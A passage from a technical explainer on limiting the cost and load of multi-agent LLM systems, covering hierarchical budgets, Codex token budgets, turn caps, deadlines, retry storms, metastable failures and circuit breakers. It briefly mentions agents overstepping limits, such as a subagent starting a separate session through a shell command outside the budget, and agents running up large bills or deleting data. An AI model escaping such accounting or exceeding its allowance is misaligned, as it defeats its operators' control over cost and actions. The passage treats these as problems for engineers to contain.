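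Even an agent that follows the limit can cost more as a result, because it does the work in one long conversation instead of several short ones. Suppose a helper has to check four sources, and each check takes 20 turns and adds 2,000 tokens per turn. With caching, at the Claude Opus 4.5 prices used earlier, the input costs $4.16 if the helper makes all four checks itself and $1.76 if it gives each check to a separate subagent.

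## Budgets for calls, tokens, time and money

A budget for the whole task limits the total tokens, calls, minutes or dollars its agents can use, so it stops a wide tree of agents, a loop between two agents or one agent that never finishes. Limits on depth and on the number of agents don't limit how much each agent uses.

### How a hierarchical budget works

In a hierarchical budget, the money passes down the tree with the work. The user gives the lead agent *B* units, and the program that runs the agents keeps the accounts:

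1. Before a model call or a paid tool call, the program works out the most that the call could cost. If the agent's balance is too small, the program refuses the call. Otherwise it reserves that amount.
2. After the call, the program records the actual cost as spent and returns the rest of the reservation to the agent's balance.
3. When an agent starts a subagent, the program takes the subagent's allowance out of the calling agent's balance.
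4. When the subagent finishes, any unused allowance goes back to the agent that called it.

At any moment, each unit is either available in some agent's balance, reserved for a call in progress, or spent. If *A*, *R* and *S* are the totals for these three, then *A* = *B* at the start and the other two are zero. Every step above moves units from one total to another without creating any, so

*A* + *R* + *S* = *B*

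throughout the task. The program refuses any call or allowance that an agent's balance can't cover, so *A* and *R* never fall below zero, and *S* can never exceed *B*.

This argument applies to call graphs of any shape. A tree can have any depth, and a cycle of agents must stop once it has used up its allowance. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves the bound for trees with any number of retries, because each retry draws on the same pool as the original attempt.

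Suppose the company allows $20 for its heat-pump report. The lead agent spends 20 cents on a plan and gives each of its four researchers $4. Three of them finish normally, but the price researcher and its checker get into a loop. The program reserves 50 cents before each round of drafting and checking, and the round then costs 30 cents.

| Event | Lead agent's balance | Researchers' balances | Spent |
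|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $20.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Lead agent writes a plan | $19.80 | $0 | $0.20 |
| Lead agent funds four researchers | $3.80 | $16.00 | $0.20 |
| Three researchers finish, having spent $7 | $8.80 | $4.00 | $7.20 |
| Loop stops after 12 rounds | $9.20 | $0 | $10.80 |
| Lead agent writes the report | $8.00 | $0 | $12.00 |

After 12 rounds the price researcher has 40 cents left, so the program blocks the next round and returns the money. The lead agent can then write the report with the latest draft on prices. If it mistakenly gives the researcher more money for the same loop, the whole task will still cost no more than $20. A depth limit would not have stopped this loop, because its two agents never go deeper than level 2.

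### What the guarantee depends on

Every paid action has to go through the program's accounts. If a subagent uses a shell command to start a separate session, that session may have a new budget or none at all. Some actions keep costing money after the call has finished, as the DN42 agent's rented servers did. To budget for a rented server, the program would have to reserve the cost of a fixed rental period and make sure the server stopped when that period ended.

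The program must also know the maximum cost of each call. For a model call, it can add the price of the input to the price of the longest output it will allow. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, built and tested such a system. Its default method of estimating tokens reserved four to six times the actual cost, which is safe but ties up money. If ten parallel calls each cost 10 cents but reserve 50 cents, an agent needs $5 to make $1 worth of calls. Counting tokens exactly brought the reservations close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds to every call.

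Models that reason before they answer are harder to budget for. According to Khan, providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit doesn't cover, so a call can cost more than the program reserved. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's controls on reasoning, with the budget as a second layer of protection.

Timeouts can break the guarantee even if the estimates are correct. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget for two payments, one for each of two workers:

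1. Worker B makes its payment.
2. Worker A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The program assumes that worker A has failed and refunds its unit.
4. Worker B uses the refunded unit to make another payment.
5. Worker A's original payment goes through, which makes three.

Their solution keeps the unit reserved until the program has proof that the payment did or did not happen. If proof never comes, the program counts the unit as spent. Some tasks will therefore stop before spending their full budget, which is usually better than paying for something twice.

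Zhu and Wang also deal with call graphs in which branches meet. If two researchers pass the same checker a reference to the same $1, the program must count $1, not $2.

### A shared pool or separate allowances

A program can let all agents draw on one pool instead of giving each an allowance. Nobody then has to guess how much each part of the task will cost, but one branch can use up the money that the others need. If the heat-pump researchers shared the $20 and the other three still spent $7, the loop could run for 42 rounds instead of 12, leaving 20 cents, which is too little for the final report.

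Separate allowances protect the other branches but can leave money unused. If the regulation researcher needed $6, it would have to stop at $4, even if the demand researcher had $1.50 left over. Allowances can also be too small. Dividing $20 equally among the 85 agents in the larger tree gives each about 24 cents, which may not cover the maximum cost of a single call.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) combines the two designs. The orchestrator divides most of the budget according to how hard it expects each part to be, or equally if it can't tell. It reserves 10% to 15% for coordination and unexpected costs, and adds to this reserve any money that finished agents return. An agent that runs short can then get more without taking it from the others. This seems a sensible default for a tree of agents, although somebody still has to decide which requests for more money to grant.

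The Codex settings in rka-oai (2026), *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)* include one token limit shared by all the agents in a run. According to rka-oai's *[codex] rollout budget implementation (2/N)*, Codex subtracts the tokens used by each response once the model finishes it. Codex tells each agent how much of the budget remains when the agent starts, and again each time the agents together use another 10% of the limit. The user can change this interval.

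When the pool is empty, Codex aborts each agent's turn the next time it records that agent's usage. rka-oai's *[codex] abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)* calls this "intentionally a soft boundary", because agents that are partway through a response can finish it, so six running agents can exceed the budget by at most six responses.

Codex counts output and new input toward the limit but not input from the cache, so agents can use far more tokens than the stated limit. In the example settings, the limit is 100,000 tokens and each new input token counts as a tenth of a token. At the polling orchestrator's cache rate of 97.8%, the agents could read about 45 million input tokens before reaching that limit if they wrote nothing. That would cost around $27 at the Claude Opus 4.5 prices used earlier. To limit the bill, a user has to convert dollars into these weighted tokens,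 and the conversion depends on how much of the input comes from the cache.

OpenAI's automated code review also warned that Codex would restart the count from zero when a user resumed a saved run. The developer didn't address this in the public discussion.

*Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* says this version was released on June 22, 2026, less than three weeks before the prompt that reportedly led to 826 child tasks.

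### Several agents counting at once

A budget is simple to enforce for one agent. In Khan's tests, a counter written in four lines of Python never exceeded its limit in 30 runs. With several agents, two may read the same balance at the same time and each decide that enough remains for its call. When Khan ran subagents in parallel with an unprotected counter, they exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. They never exceeded it with a lock that let only one agent at a time check and update the balance.

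Khan's own system prevents this mistake earlier. It is written in Rust, a programming language that can forbid copying a value, so code that gives the same budget to two subagents doesn't compile. Khan found 11 reports of problems with budgets and delegation in public discussions of agent software, so the mistake also happens in practice.

Microsoft made a similar mistake while building TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of agent runs. A research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate programs under a shared cap of $2. Each program counted only its own spending, so together they could spend $4. Every test passed because each program stayed within $2 by its own count. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count into one ledger that both programs read and update.

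Enforcing a strict limit through a shared ledger adds delay, because agents on different computers have to contact the ledger before every call. By default, TokenOps avoids this delay by checking a local copy and updating the ledger just after each call, so agents that run at the same time can briefly exceed the limit.

### Checks before a call and alerts after the bill

A program that checks the total only after each call can't prevent one large call from going over the limit. Ye and Tan tested their budgets on 50 research topics, with three agents working on each. The allowances never added up to more than the total, but one agent used 56,000 tokens against a cap of 40,000 before the program stopped it. The provider reports token use only when a call is complete, so the program couldn't have stopped the agent earlier without reserving in advance the most tokens the call could use.

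Before a call, TokenOps can check whether the most expensive possible response fits in the remaining budget. If it doesn't, TokenOps shortens the permitted output or stops the run. When about 80% of the budget is spent, it switches to a cheaper model and prompts the agent to answer with what it has. Once TokenOps has stopped a run, it blocks all further calls until a person resumes it.

Microsoft compared 27 trials with and without these controls. The average cost per run fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The results are encouraging, but the sample is small, and a system that enforces a cap would be expected to stay within it. Microsoft doesn't report how many answers were right.

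A limit can also apply to a single request, an agent, a task or a whole account:

| Limit applies to | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| One request | A single endless response | An agent makes thousands of ordinary requests |
| One agent | An agent that never finishes | Many agents each stay just under the limit |
| One task | A whole tree of agents | A scheduled job keeps starting new tasks |
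| One account | All spending on the account | One task uses up everyone's money for the month |

Many companies send their requests to models through a gateway, a service that can count and refuse them. Three of the gateways in Microsoft's own comparison can refuse requests as they arrive, so Microsoft goes too far when it argues that a monthly cap can't stop a runaway because it acts only after the run has finished. A better objection is that gateways usually count by user, team or access key. They can't identify which requests belong to the same task, so they either let one task use the whole allowance or block unrelated work along with that task.

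Cloud bills arrive later still, because providers calculate many charges after a customer has used the service. The DN42 agent spent an average of about $270 an hour, so it would have spent another $2,200 before an alert that arrived eight hours late. For companies that run all their models on Amazon's Bedrock service, Khan recommends its budget actions, which cut off access automatically at a threshold. These actions can't set separate budgets for the agents in a session or cover spending with other providers.

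### Turn caps

A turn cap limits how many times one agent can go through its loop. Developers can set one for each Claude Code subagent with the maxTurns field. The spelling has to be exact because Claude Code, according to Anthropic, ignores unrecognised fields without reporting an error. A developer who types "maxturns" gets a subagent with no cap, and may find out only from the debug log or the bill.

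Turn caps are easy to understand, but they control cost only roughly. At the prices and context growth used earlier, an agent with a 50-turn cap can use $1.85 of input, and one with a 100-turn cap can use $6.20. A tree of 85 agents that each take 50 turns would use about $157 of input, even though no agent exceeded its cap.

Even so, a low cap can save many tokens in a loop between a worker and a checker. Ye and Tan had one agent write code and another review it, on 70 programming problems. With up to six rounds and no token limit, the agents used an average of 34,606 tokens. Average use fell by 90%, to 3,461, when they had three rounds, a budget of 50,000 tokens and regular updates on how much they had used.

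The token limit probably contributed little to this, because the average run used only 7% of its allowed tokens. The lower number of rounds and the updates are more likely causes. The share of problems solved also fell, from 60.0% to 52.9%. Ye and Tan note that this difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

### Passing deadlines down

A subagent can stay within its budget and still waste money if it is working on an answer that nobody is waiting for. Suppose the lead agent stops waiting for the price researcher after 30 minutes. If the researcher started a helper after 29 minutes and gave it its own 30-minute limit, the helper can keep working for 29 minutes after the lead agent has stopped waiting. Each further level of delegation can add nearly another half hour.

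The program can prevent this by passing down a deadline instead of a new time limit. If the company needs the report at 10:00, the lead agent might keep ten minutes for writing and give the researchers a deadline of 9:50. The researchers might then give their helpers until 9:45. A subagent can have a shorter limit of its own, but its deadline can never be later than its caller's. Clocks on different computers may differ, so passing on the minutes remaining is often safer.

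A long fixed timeout works badly with this scheme. Workers in Codex's spreadsheet tool have a half-hour limit by default, so one that started at 9:44 could run until 10:14. OpenAI says the caller can set a shorter limit for a batch, but the caller would have to work out how much time is left.

Before starting a subagent, the program should also check that enough time remains for a useful answer. A subagent that needs ten minutes but has only three will spend money without producing one. The program needs a spending limit as well as a deadline, because an agent can spend a lot in a short time. Mandiant's accounting agent spent about $50,000 in less than an hour.

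### Agents that can see their budget

An agent that knows how much it has left could plan its work accordingly, and some experiments suggest that this helps. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web research agents up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. After each tool call, some of the agents saw how many they had used and how many remained. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching, this raised accuracy for all three models tested:

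| Model | Budget hidden | Budget shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% | 14.0% |

The agents that couldn't see the budget tended to stop too early. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, they used about 14 of their 100 searches on average. Agents that could see a budget of 10 answered about as many questions correctly as agents with a hidden budget of 100 (12.8% against 12.6%), and cost 6.8 cents per question instead of 9.9. When both had a budget of 10, though, agents that could see it spent more than those that couldn't (6.8 cents against 5.2) and answered more questions correctly.

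Liu and colleagues then built a fuller system, BATS, which also plans its searches, checks its answers and uses any remaining budget for new attempts. It reached 24.6% accuracy with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it stopped at its first verified answer, accuracy was 18.7%, and without planning and checking this fell to 14.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the budget better, not just from seeing it. All of these models date from 2025, so the comparisons are more useful now than the scores.

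Agents are worse at judging whether their remaining budget is enough. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models on puzzles, web research, software bugs and warehouse management. They replayed each run and asked the model at every step how much more budget it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. In all four settings, every model underestimated how much more it would need more often than it overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They usually predicted failure only in the last fifth of the run.

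Better models were not reliably better at estimating their remaining cost. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 71.9% of the software bugs, but the range it gave for its remaining cost contained the true figure only 30.3% of the time. Training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at predicting whether it would succeed from 25.5% to about 90%, but even after further training, its cost ranges contained the true figure at most 47% of the time.

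These late warnings still have some value. Lin and colleagues found that stopping a run when the model called the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs. It also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. That trade is worthwhile for routine tasks that are easy to repeat, but not when a missed success would matter a lot.

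Some researchers train agents to follow a budget instead of only showing it to them. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent must announce how many tokens it will use for each step and then keep to that number. Its budget covers only the text it writes, so it has little reason to limit the tokens it uses rereading a long conversation.

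The program that runs the agents has to enforce their budget, even if their prompts state it. Ye and Tan cite earlier work in which models often exceeded the limits in their prompts, especially tight ones.

### Objections to budgets

The most common complaint about budgets is that they can cut off work that is almost finished. If an agent has spent $19 on a report and needs $2 more, a strict $20 limit may leave the company with nothing usable. Developers can reduce this problem in several ways.

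A program can save checkpoints, copies of the drafts, sources and decisions so far, so that a later run can continue from them. It can also set aside a reserve for the final report before any research begins. In the heat-pump example, the lead agent's balance served this purpose because none of the researchers could draw on it. Codex's shared pool has no such reserve, so agents rely mainly on its reminders to finish in time.

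The program can also pause the task and ask a person for more money. This works best if the request says what the agents have finished, what remains and how much the remaining work will cost. But agents tend to underestimate that cost, so a person who approves $2 will probably get another request. Frequent requests can also become a formality, as they did for Jenkins.

A budget also doesn't show whether an answer is right. Microsoft says TokenOps can stop a run for spending too much or repeating itself, but not for being wrong. A tight budget may make errors more likely if an agent saves money by skipping its checks. The company could set aside money for the checker, as with the final report, although the checker can make mistakes too.

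The hardest objection to answer is that some of the most harmful actions cost almost nothing. An agent can delete a database or email a confidential file for a fraction of a cent. Zhu and Wang partly address this by giving each task several budgets in different units. For example, an agent that responds to computer failures might have a limit of 20 changes to live systems as well as a limit on money. The limit on changes would contain an agent that keeps making small mistakes, but it wouldn't stop one whose first change deletes the customer records. For actions like that, the company needs to withhold permission or require a person's approval each time.

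## Retry storms and overload that outlasts its cause

A budget limits what one task can spend, but many tasks that each stay within budget can still overload a service they all use. Retries make this more likely. Retrying a failed call usually works, because most faults are brief and affect few requests. But if calls fail because the service is overloaded, every retry adds to the load. A retry storm is an overload that clients prolong by retrying the requests it caused to fail.

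### How retries multiply across layers

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from the company's book on running large services, gives the example of a web page that reaches a database through a frontend server and a backend server. The page, the frontend and the backend each try up to four times. If the database is too overloaded to answer, one click leads to the following:

1. The backend queries the database four times, then reports a failure to the frontend.
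2. The frontend sends its request to the backend four times, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 queries.
3. The page sends its request to the frontend four times, which makes 4 × 16 = 64 queries.

In general, the maximum is the product of the attempts allowed at each layer. The average is usually much lower, because the retries stop at the first success. If each query fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, a limit of *n* attempts leads on average to

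1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − *p*ⁿ)/(1 − *p*)

queries. One layer has a limit of 4, and three layers together have a limit of 64.

| Share of queries that fail | Average queries, one layer | Average queries, three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 47.4 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 |

At a failure rate of 5%, the two extra layers make almost no difference. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a 2026 survey by the monitoring company Datadog that found the same error rate for calls to language models. A developer who tests the system on a normal day will therefore see nothing wrong. The extra queries arrive when nearly everything is failing, which is when the database can least handle them.

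### How a brief fault becomes a lasting overload

A metastable failure continues after the event that triggered it has ended. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the concept to explain failures that look different but share this pattern.

Suppose a database of heat-pump prices can answer 300 queries a second and normally receives 280. A client that gets no answer within one second sends its query once more. The database works through queries in the order they arrive, including those whose senders have stopped waiting.

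1. **Trigger:** A fault stops the database for ten seconds. Queries and retries keep arriving, so about 5,300 are waiting when it restarts.
2. **Slow responses:** The database answers 300 queries a second again, but a new query has to wait almost 18 seconds for its turn.
3. **Timeouts:** Every client gives up after one second, so the database spends all its time on answers that nobody is waiting for.
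4. **Retries:** Every client sends its query a second time, which raises the load from 280 to 560 queries a second.
5. **No recovery:** The queue grows by 260 queries a second, although the fault is over and the original demand is still below capacity.

Without retries, 2,800 queries would be waiting after the fault. The queue would shrink by 20 a second, and after about two minutes clients would start getting answers in time. With retries, each query arrives twice, so the queue shrinks only if demand falls below 150 queries a second.

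Below 150 queries a second, this database therefore recovers from any temporary fault by itself, a state Bronson and colleagues call stable. Between 150 and 300, it is in a state they call vulnerable: it works normally until something disturbs it, and then it may stay overloaded. Companies often run services in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. To keep the load below half of the database's capacity, the company in this example would have to pay for nearly twice as much capacity.

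Caches can create the same vulnerability. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database.

Recovery is even harder if overloaded servers crash. Google describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. Lowering the load to 9,000 probably won't help, because the few servers still working have to handle all of it. If only 10% of the servers are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000.

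### How often this happens

Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, then added one from inside Twitter. The 22 cases came from 11 organisations. Retries helped sustain 12 of the 21 public cases. About 45% of the cases began with engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration, and about 35% involved a spike in load. The longest outage lasted more than three days. In over half of the cases, engineers ended the failure by directly reducing the load, for example by refusing requests.

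Metastable failures are a small share of all incidents but a larger share of the serious ones. At least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable failures. These figures are somewhat uncertain, because companies mainly publish reports about severe outages, and some of the reports lacked the detail to confirm what kept the failure going.

The idea is also older than its name. Brooker (2021), an engineer who writes about distributed systems, welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought they overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew the problem well.

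### Google Cloud's outage of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, a large part of Google Cloud stopped working because of a fault in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request is authorised and within its quota. Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report in full on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

Google had added a new feature to Service Control two weeks earlier. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered its database, and Google's systems copied the change worldwide within seconds. The new code could not handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

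Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions began to recover. In larger ones, such as us-central1 in Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database table they all read. The copies did not use randomised exponential backoff, in which each client waits longer after every failure and adds a random delay so that clients don't all retry together. Engineers had to slow down the restarts and send some traffic to other databases. Full recovery in us-central1 took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

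In us-central1, the overload outlasted the original fault. But it came from restarting servers, and Google doesn't say whether it would have continued if engineers hadn't intervened. It may have been a metastable failure or just a very slow recovery.

### Predicting and explaining the failure

A load test can take a day or more to set up and run, so engineers can't try every combination of timeouts, retries and queue lengths. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model that predicts which combinations are dangerous.

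Their main example is a server that can handle 10 requests a second on average and receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds and retry up to three times. In a simulation, demand rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returned to 9.5. Ten minutes later the queue was still full, and the server was doing almost no useful work.

The model tracks the number of requests at the server and the number waiting to be retried, then calculates how the two are most likely to change. Both tend to fall when the queue is short and rise once it passes a tipping point. Alvaro and colleagues put the tipping point at between 65 and 100 requests in different parts of their analysis, which makes sense because a queue of 90 takes nine seconds to clear. Without retries there is no tipping point, because whether the server eventually clears its queue depends only on whether it has spare capacity.

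The model also predicts that recovery times rise sharply once the queue has room for more than about 75 requests. It predicts a quick recovery if demand is limited to 8 requests a second, and a simulation confirmed this. That is a much smaller cut than the price database needed, probably because the server's queue has a maximum length. This keeps waits close to the timeout, so some answers still arrive in time. Alvaro and colleagues had to calibrate the model with simulation data, so it reduces the need for load tests but doesn't replace them.

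*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach mistakes overload, the usual symptom, for the cause of the failure. It attributes the failure to a loop of components that each react sensibly to a problem but make it worse for one another. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, which lengthens the server's queue. A server with a long queue works through it in order, including retries of requests it has already answered, which delays the next client. Poor scheduling then keeps the loop going.

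They support this with a model of a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and receives 30. The standard remedy is to reduce client demand, but they argue that answering original requests before retries can remove the failure without reducing demand. They also describe a gaming company whose number of active servers kept swinging up and down, a metastable failure that overload would not explain.

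Both explanations describe a loop that keeps itself going, so they have more in common than the dispute suggests. They differ more on what engineers should look for and change. Putting original requests first also requires a server to recognise retries, which is harder when an agent sends them.

### Experiments on language-model servers

In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) reproduced lasting overload on a single GPU running vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. They sent it calls with about 12,000 input tokens each. Clients waited up to 120 seconds for a complete answer and retried up to three times.

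Demand started at 60% of the server's capacity, rose to 270% for 107 seconds, and then returned to 60% for 12 minutes. The table shows the results from one of the three models tested, for calls that arrived during those 12 minutes.

| Clients retry | Server cancels abandoned calls | Calls answered | Recovery after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72–75% | 8–9 minutes |
| No | Yes | 89–91% | 6 minutes |
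| Yes | No | 0% | None within 12 minutes |
| Yes | Yes | 13–15% | None within 12 minutes |

When clients retried and the server didn't cancel abandoned calls, each call led to four attempts, so demand of 60% of capacity became a load of about 240%. The other two models also failed to recover when clients retried.

Cancellation didn't solve the problem, even though it stops the server from working for clients that have left, apparently because of when the retries reached the GPU. Each retry joined the back of a queue about 120 seconds long, so the retries that the server processed typically started less than half a second before their deadline. The server then cancelled them, and the clients sent them again. In the runs that Zhang and Wang traced in detail, 79% to 85% of the input tokens that the server processed belonged to calls it later cancelled.

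The server's statistics left out much of this work. vLLM adds a call's input tokens to its main counter only when the first output token appears, so the counter missed a third to half of all the input processed. An operator relying on it could have thought the server was much less busy than it was.

The size of the surge also mattered. After a surge to 150% of capacity, all three models recovered even though clients retried. That surge left a backlog of about 54 seconds of work, well under the 120-second timeout, while the larger surge left 182 seconds. With a ten-minute timeout, the same loop could therefore start only once the backlog reached about ten minutes.

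With a limit on the number of calls at the server, service recovered when the server answered the newest calls first but not when it answered them in order of arrival, which supports the argument about scheduling.

These calls were artificial and arrived on schedule whether or not the server had answered earlier ones. A real agent usually waits for an answer before making its next call, so a slow server should receive fewer calls from each agent. This might make a lasting overload less likely.

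Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* that agents can cause overload that outlasts its cause even without retries. They replayed 216 recorded sessions of agents doing tasks on a computer, with each call waiting for the previous one to finish. New sessions arrived at 3.3 a minute. When that rate doubled for ten minutes, the system's useful output over the following hour fell by 88%, from 138 sessions to 17.

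The cause was a shortage of space in the prompt cache. Slower calls made each session last longer while new sessions kept arriving, so the active sessions' conversations no longer fit in the cache. The server had to reprocess them from the beginning, which slowed every call further. The share of input that came from the cache fell from 95% to 27%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 0.2 seconds to about a minute.

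The failure came with little warning, because the server had been using only a twelfth of its capacity for processing input. A smaller surge of 33% caused no lasting harm. In a separate test with a burst of short sessions, ending all of those sessions restored service within two minutes. This is strong evidence that the leftover sessions kept the failure going, although the test used only two GPUs.

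A third experiment, *ContinuityBench* (2026), produced a retry storm by accident while testing what happens when a model provider fails and a program switches to another. The backup provider accepted only 15 requests a minute, and 100 conversations switched to it at once. Most got an error, waited for the same fixed time and tried again together. The retries grew to thousands of requests a minute, and the system never regained access to the backup. If the requests had been spread out, the backup would have accepted all 100 in about seven minutes. *FailureAtlas* (2026) also lists this failure, but its evidence comes from the *ContinuityBench* tests and a simulation based on them, so it isn't a second case.

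### What agents add

All three experiments measured how servers respond to calls from many clients. None measured retries at every level of an agent system, so the combined effect of those retries has to be estimated.

Suppose the heat-pump company's price researcher uses a search tool that calls a language model. OpenAI's Python library retries a failed call twice by default, for three attempts in all. The search tool might also try three times, and the researcher might use the tool three times before giving up. If the lead agent then starts one replacement researcher, a single failing search can lead to 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 model calls. With four researchers using the same tool, the total could reach 216.

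Retries at two levels already occur in practice. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), an experiment on negotiation between agents, the program retried each call up to 10 times if the provider refused it, and asked the model again up to three times if its answer was unusable. One decision could take 11 × 4 = 44 calls. The retries worked well, and the program ran out of them only 20 times across 950 games, all with one model whose provider kept refusing requests. That is consistent with the calculation for three layers, where retries add few calls until most calls fail.

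Retries can be hard to count because a company's gateway may add its own. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026) points out that the application's metrics then cover only its calls to the gateway. A developer may see one slow call when the provider received several.

In an ordinary program, the developer sets the maximum number of retries. An agent can also decide for itself to try again, and small changes in wording can affect that decision. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) asked models what to do after a tool call timed out. When it was unclear how far the agent could trust a check on the call's status, two models chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often if "retry" was the first option listed. A fixed retry limit would not vary with the order of options. The study used only four artificial tasks, and the effect came mainly from two of them.

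An agent may also reword a request that failed, which makes it look new to the server, just as rewording hides repetition from a detector that uses hashes. A server that puts original requests first would give the reworded request priority, and one that limits retries would not count it toward the limit. Zhang and Wang found that OpenAI's library labels its own retries with a count, but the library can't label a retry that the model has reworded. This problem is inferred from how the methods work, and none of these studies measured how often agents reword failed requests during an outage.

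Agents' retries can also be larger than the calls they repeat, because the failed attempt stays in the context. *Why Retrying Fails* uses a simplified model in which earlier failures make later errors more likely, and proves that clearing the context before each retry reduces the number of attempts needed. The proof applies to real agents only if they behave like the model.

Abandoning a model call can be expensive too, because the provider may complete it and charge for it even if the client never receives the answer, as *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* notes. Replacing a whole subagent costs more. If the price researcher fails on its fiftieth turn, a replacement that starts over repeats the 49 turns that worked. At the prices used earlier, that adds almost $2 in input charges, even with caching.

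Many agents depend on the same few model providers, so they can all start retrying at once. On February 27, 2026, a configuration change disrupted a safety filter that every Gemini model on Google's cloud platform used, and customers received overload errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes (Google Cloud, 2026). Switching to a different Gemini model would not have helped. The incident shows that many agents can lose their model at the same time. Google doesn't mention retries, so the incident doesn't show that they prolonged the outage.

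Switching to a backup can move the overload to the backup. In October 2026, a power failure shut down one of Google's data centre zones in London. Work that moved automatically to the neighbouring zones filled their spare capacity, and customers across the region saw errors. Agents that all switch to the same backup provider could overload it in the same way.

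## Circuit breakers, retry limits and stopping a tree of agents

Engineers often end a retry storm by sending less work to the overloaded service. A circuit breaker does this automatically. It stops calls to a failing service for a time, then tests whether the service has recovered. The software engineer Michael Nygard popularised the idea in the book *Release It!* and summarised it in *Failure Comes in Flavors*, the slides for a 2008 talk. Nygard argues that faults in a remote service tend to last for minutes or hours, so an immediate retry will very probably fail too.

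### How a circuit breaker works

A circuit breaker sits between callers and a service. Its states take their names from electrical circuits, where current flows only if the circuit is closed.

1. **Closed:** Calls go through. The breaker counts failures and resets the count to zero after a success. If the count reaches a threshold, the breaker opens.
2. **Open:** The breaker refuses every call immediately and starts a timer.
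3. **Half-open:** When the timer ends, the breaker lets one trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again for another full waiting time.

Suppose the four heat-pump researchers share a search tool whose calls time out after ten seconds. Its circuit breaker trips after five failures and then blocks calls for one minute.

| Time | Breaker | Event |
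|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Closed | The search service stops answering, and each researcher sends a search |
| 10:00:10 | Closed | Four searches time out, and the researchers try again |
| 10:00:20 | Open | The fifth failure trips the breaker |
| 10:01:20 | Half-open | One search goes through as a trial |
| 10:01:30 | Open | The trial times out |
| 10:02:00 | Open | The service recovers |
| 10:02:30 | Closed | The next trial succeeds |

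With the breaker, nine searches reach the broken service. Without it, researchers who kept retrying would have sent 48. However, the breaker makes them wait 30 seconds longer than necessary after the service recovers.

*Circuit Breaker* (Fowler, 2014) gives code for a breaker with the same threshold of five and suggests alternatives, such as tripping when half of all calls fail. Some errors should not count. For example, a search for a page that doesn't exist will fail even if the service is healthy. In Microsoft's current description, the breaker counts only failures within a recent period, so that occasional errors over a long time don't add up.

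An open breaker protects the search service but can raise the model bill. While searches were timing out, each researcher could make at most six attempts a minute. The breaker refuses calls instantly, so a researcher whose model responds in three seconds could make 20 attempts a minute. With 50,000 tokens of cached context, that would cost about 50 cents a minute at the prices used earlier. The program can avoid this by pausing the agent until the breaker's next trial call. It could also give the agent older data, as Fowler suggests, provided the data includes a date that the agent can report.

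All the agents should share one breaker. If each agent in the 85-agent tree had its own, they could send 425 failing searches before every breaker opened. Separate breakers that respond to the failure rate can also trip too early. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) reports a simulation of 100 separate clients in which the breakers began to trip at about half the intended failure rate, because each breaker measured the rate from only its own client's few calls. Subagents that make a handful of searches and then finish would also give their breakers few calls to measure. Brooker notes that sharing information between clients adds complexity, but a program that runs all the agents already has a place to keep a shared breaker.

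### Limits on retries

A retry budget limits retries without stopping first attempts. Google's *Handling Overload* describes two limits. A request gets at most three attempts, and a client retries only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. If a service refuses nearly all of 1,000 requests a minute, the first limit alone lets the load grow to almost 3,000 a minute, while both limits together keep it to about 1,100.

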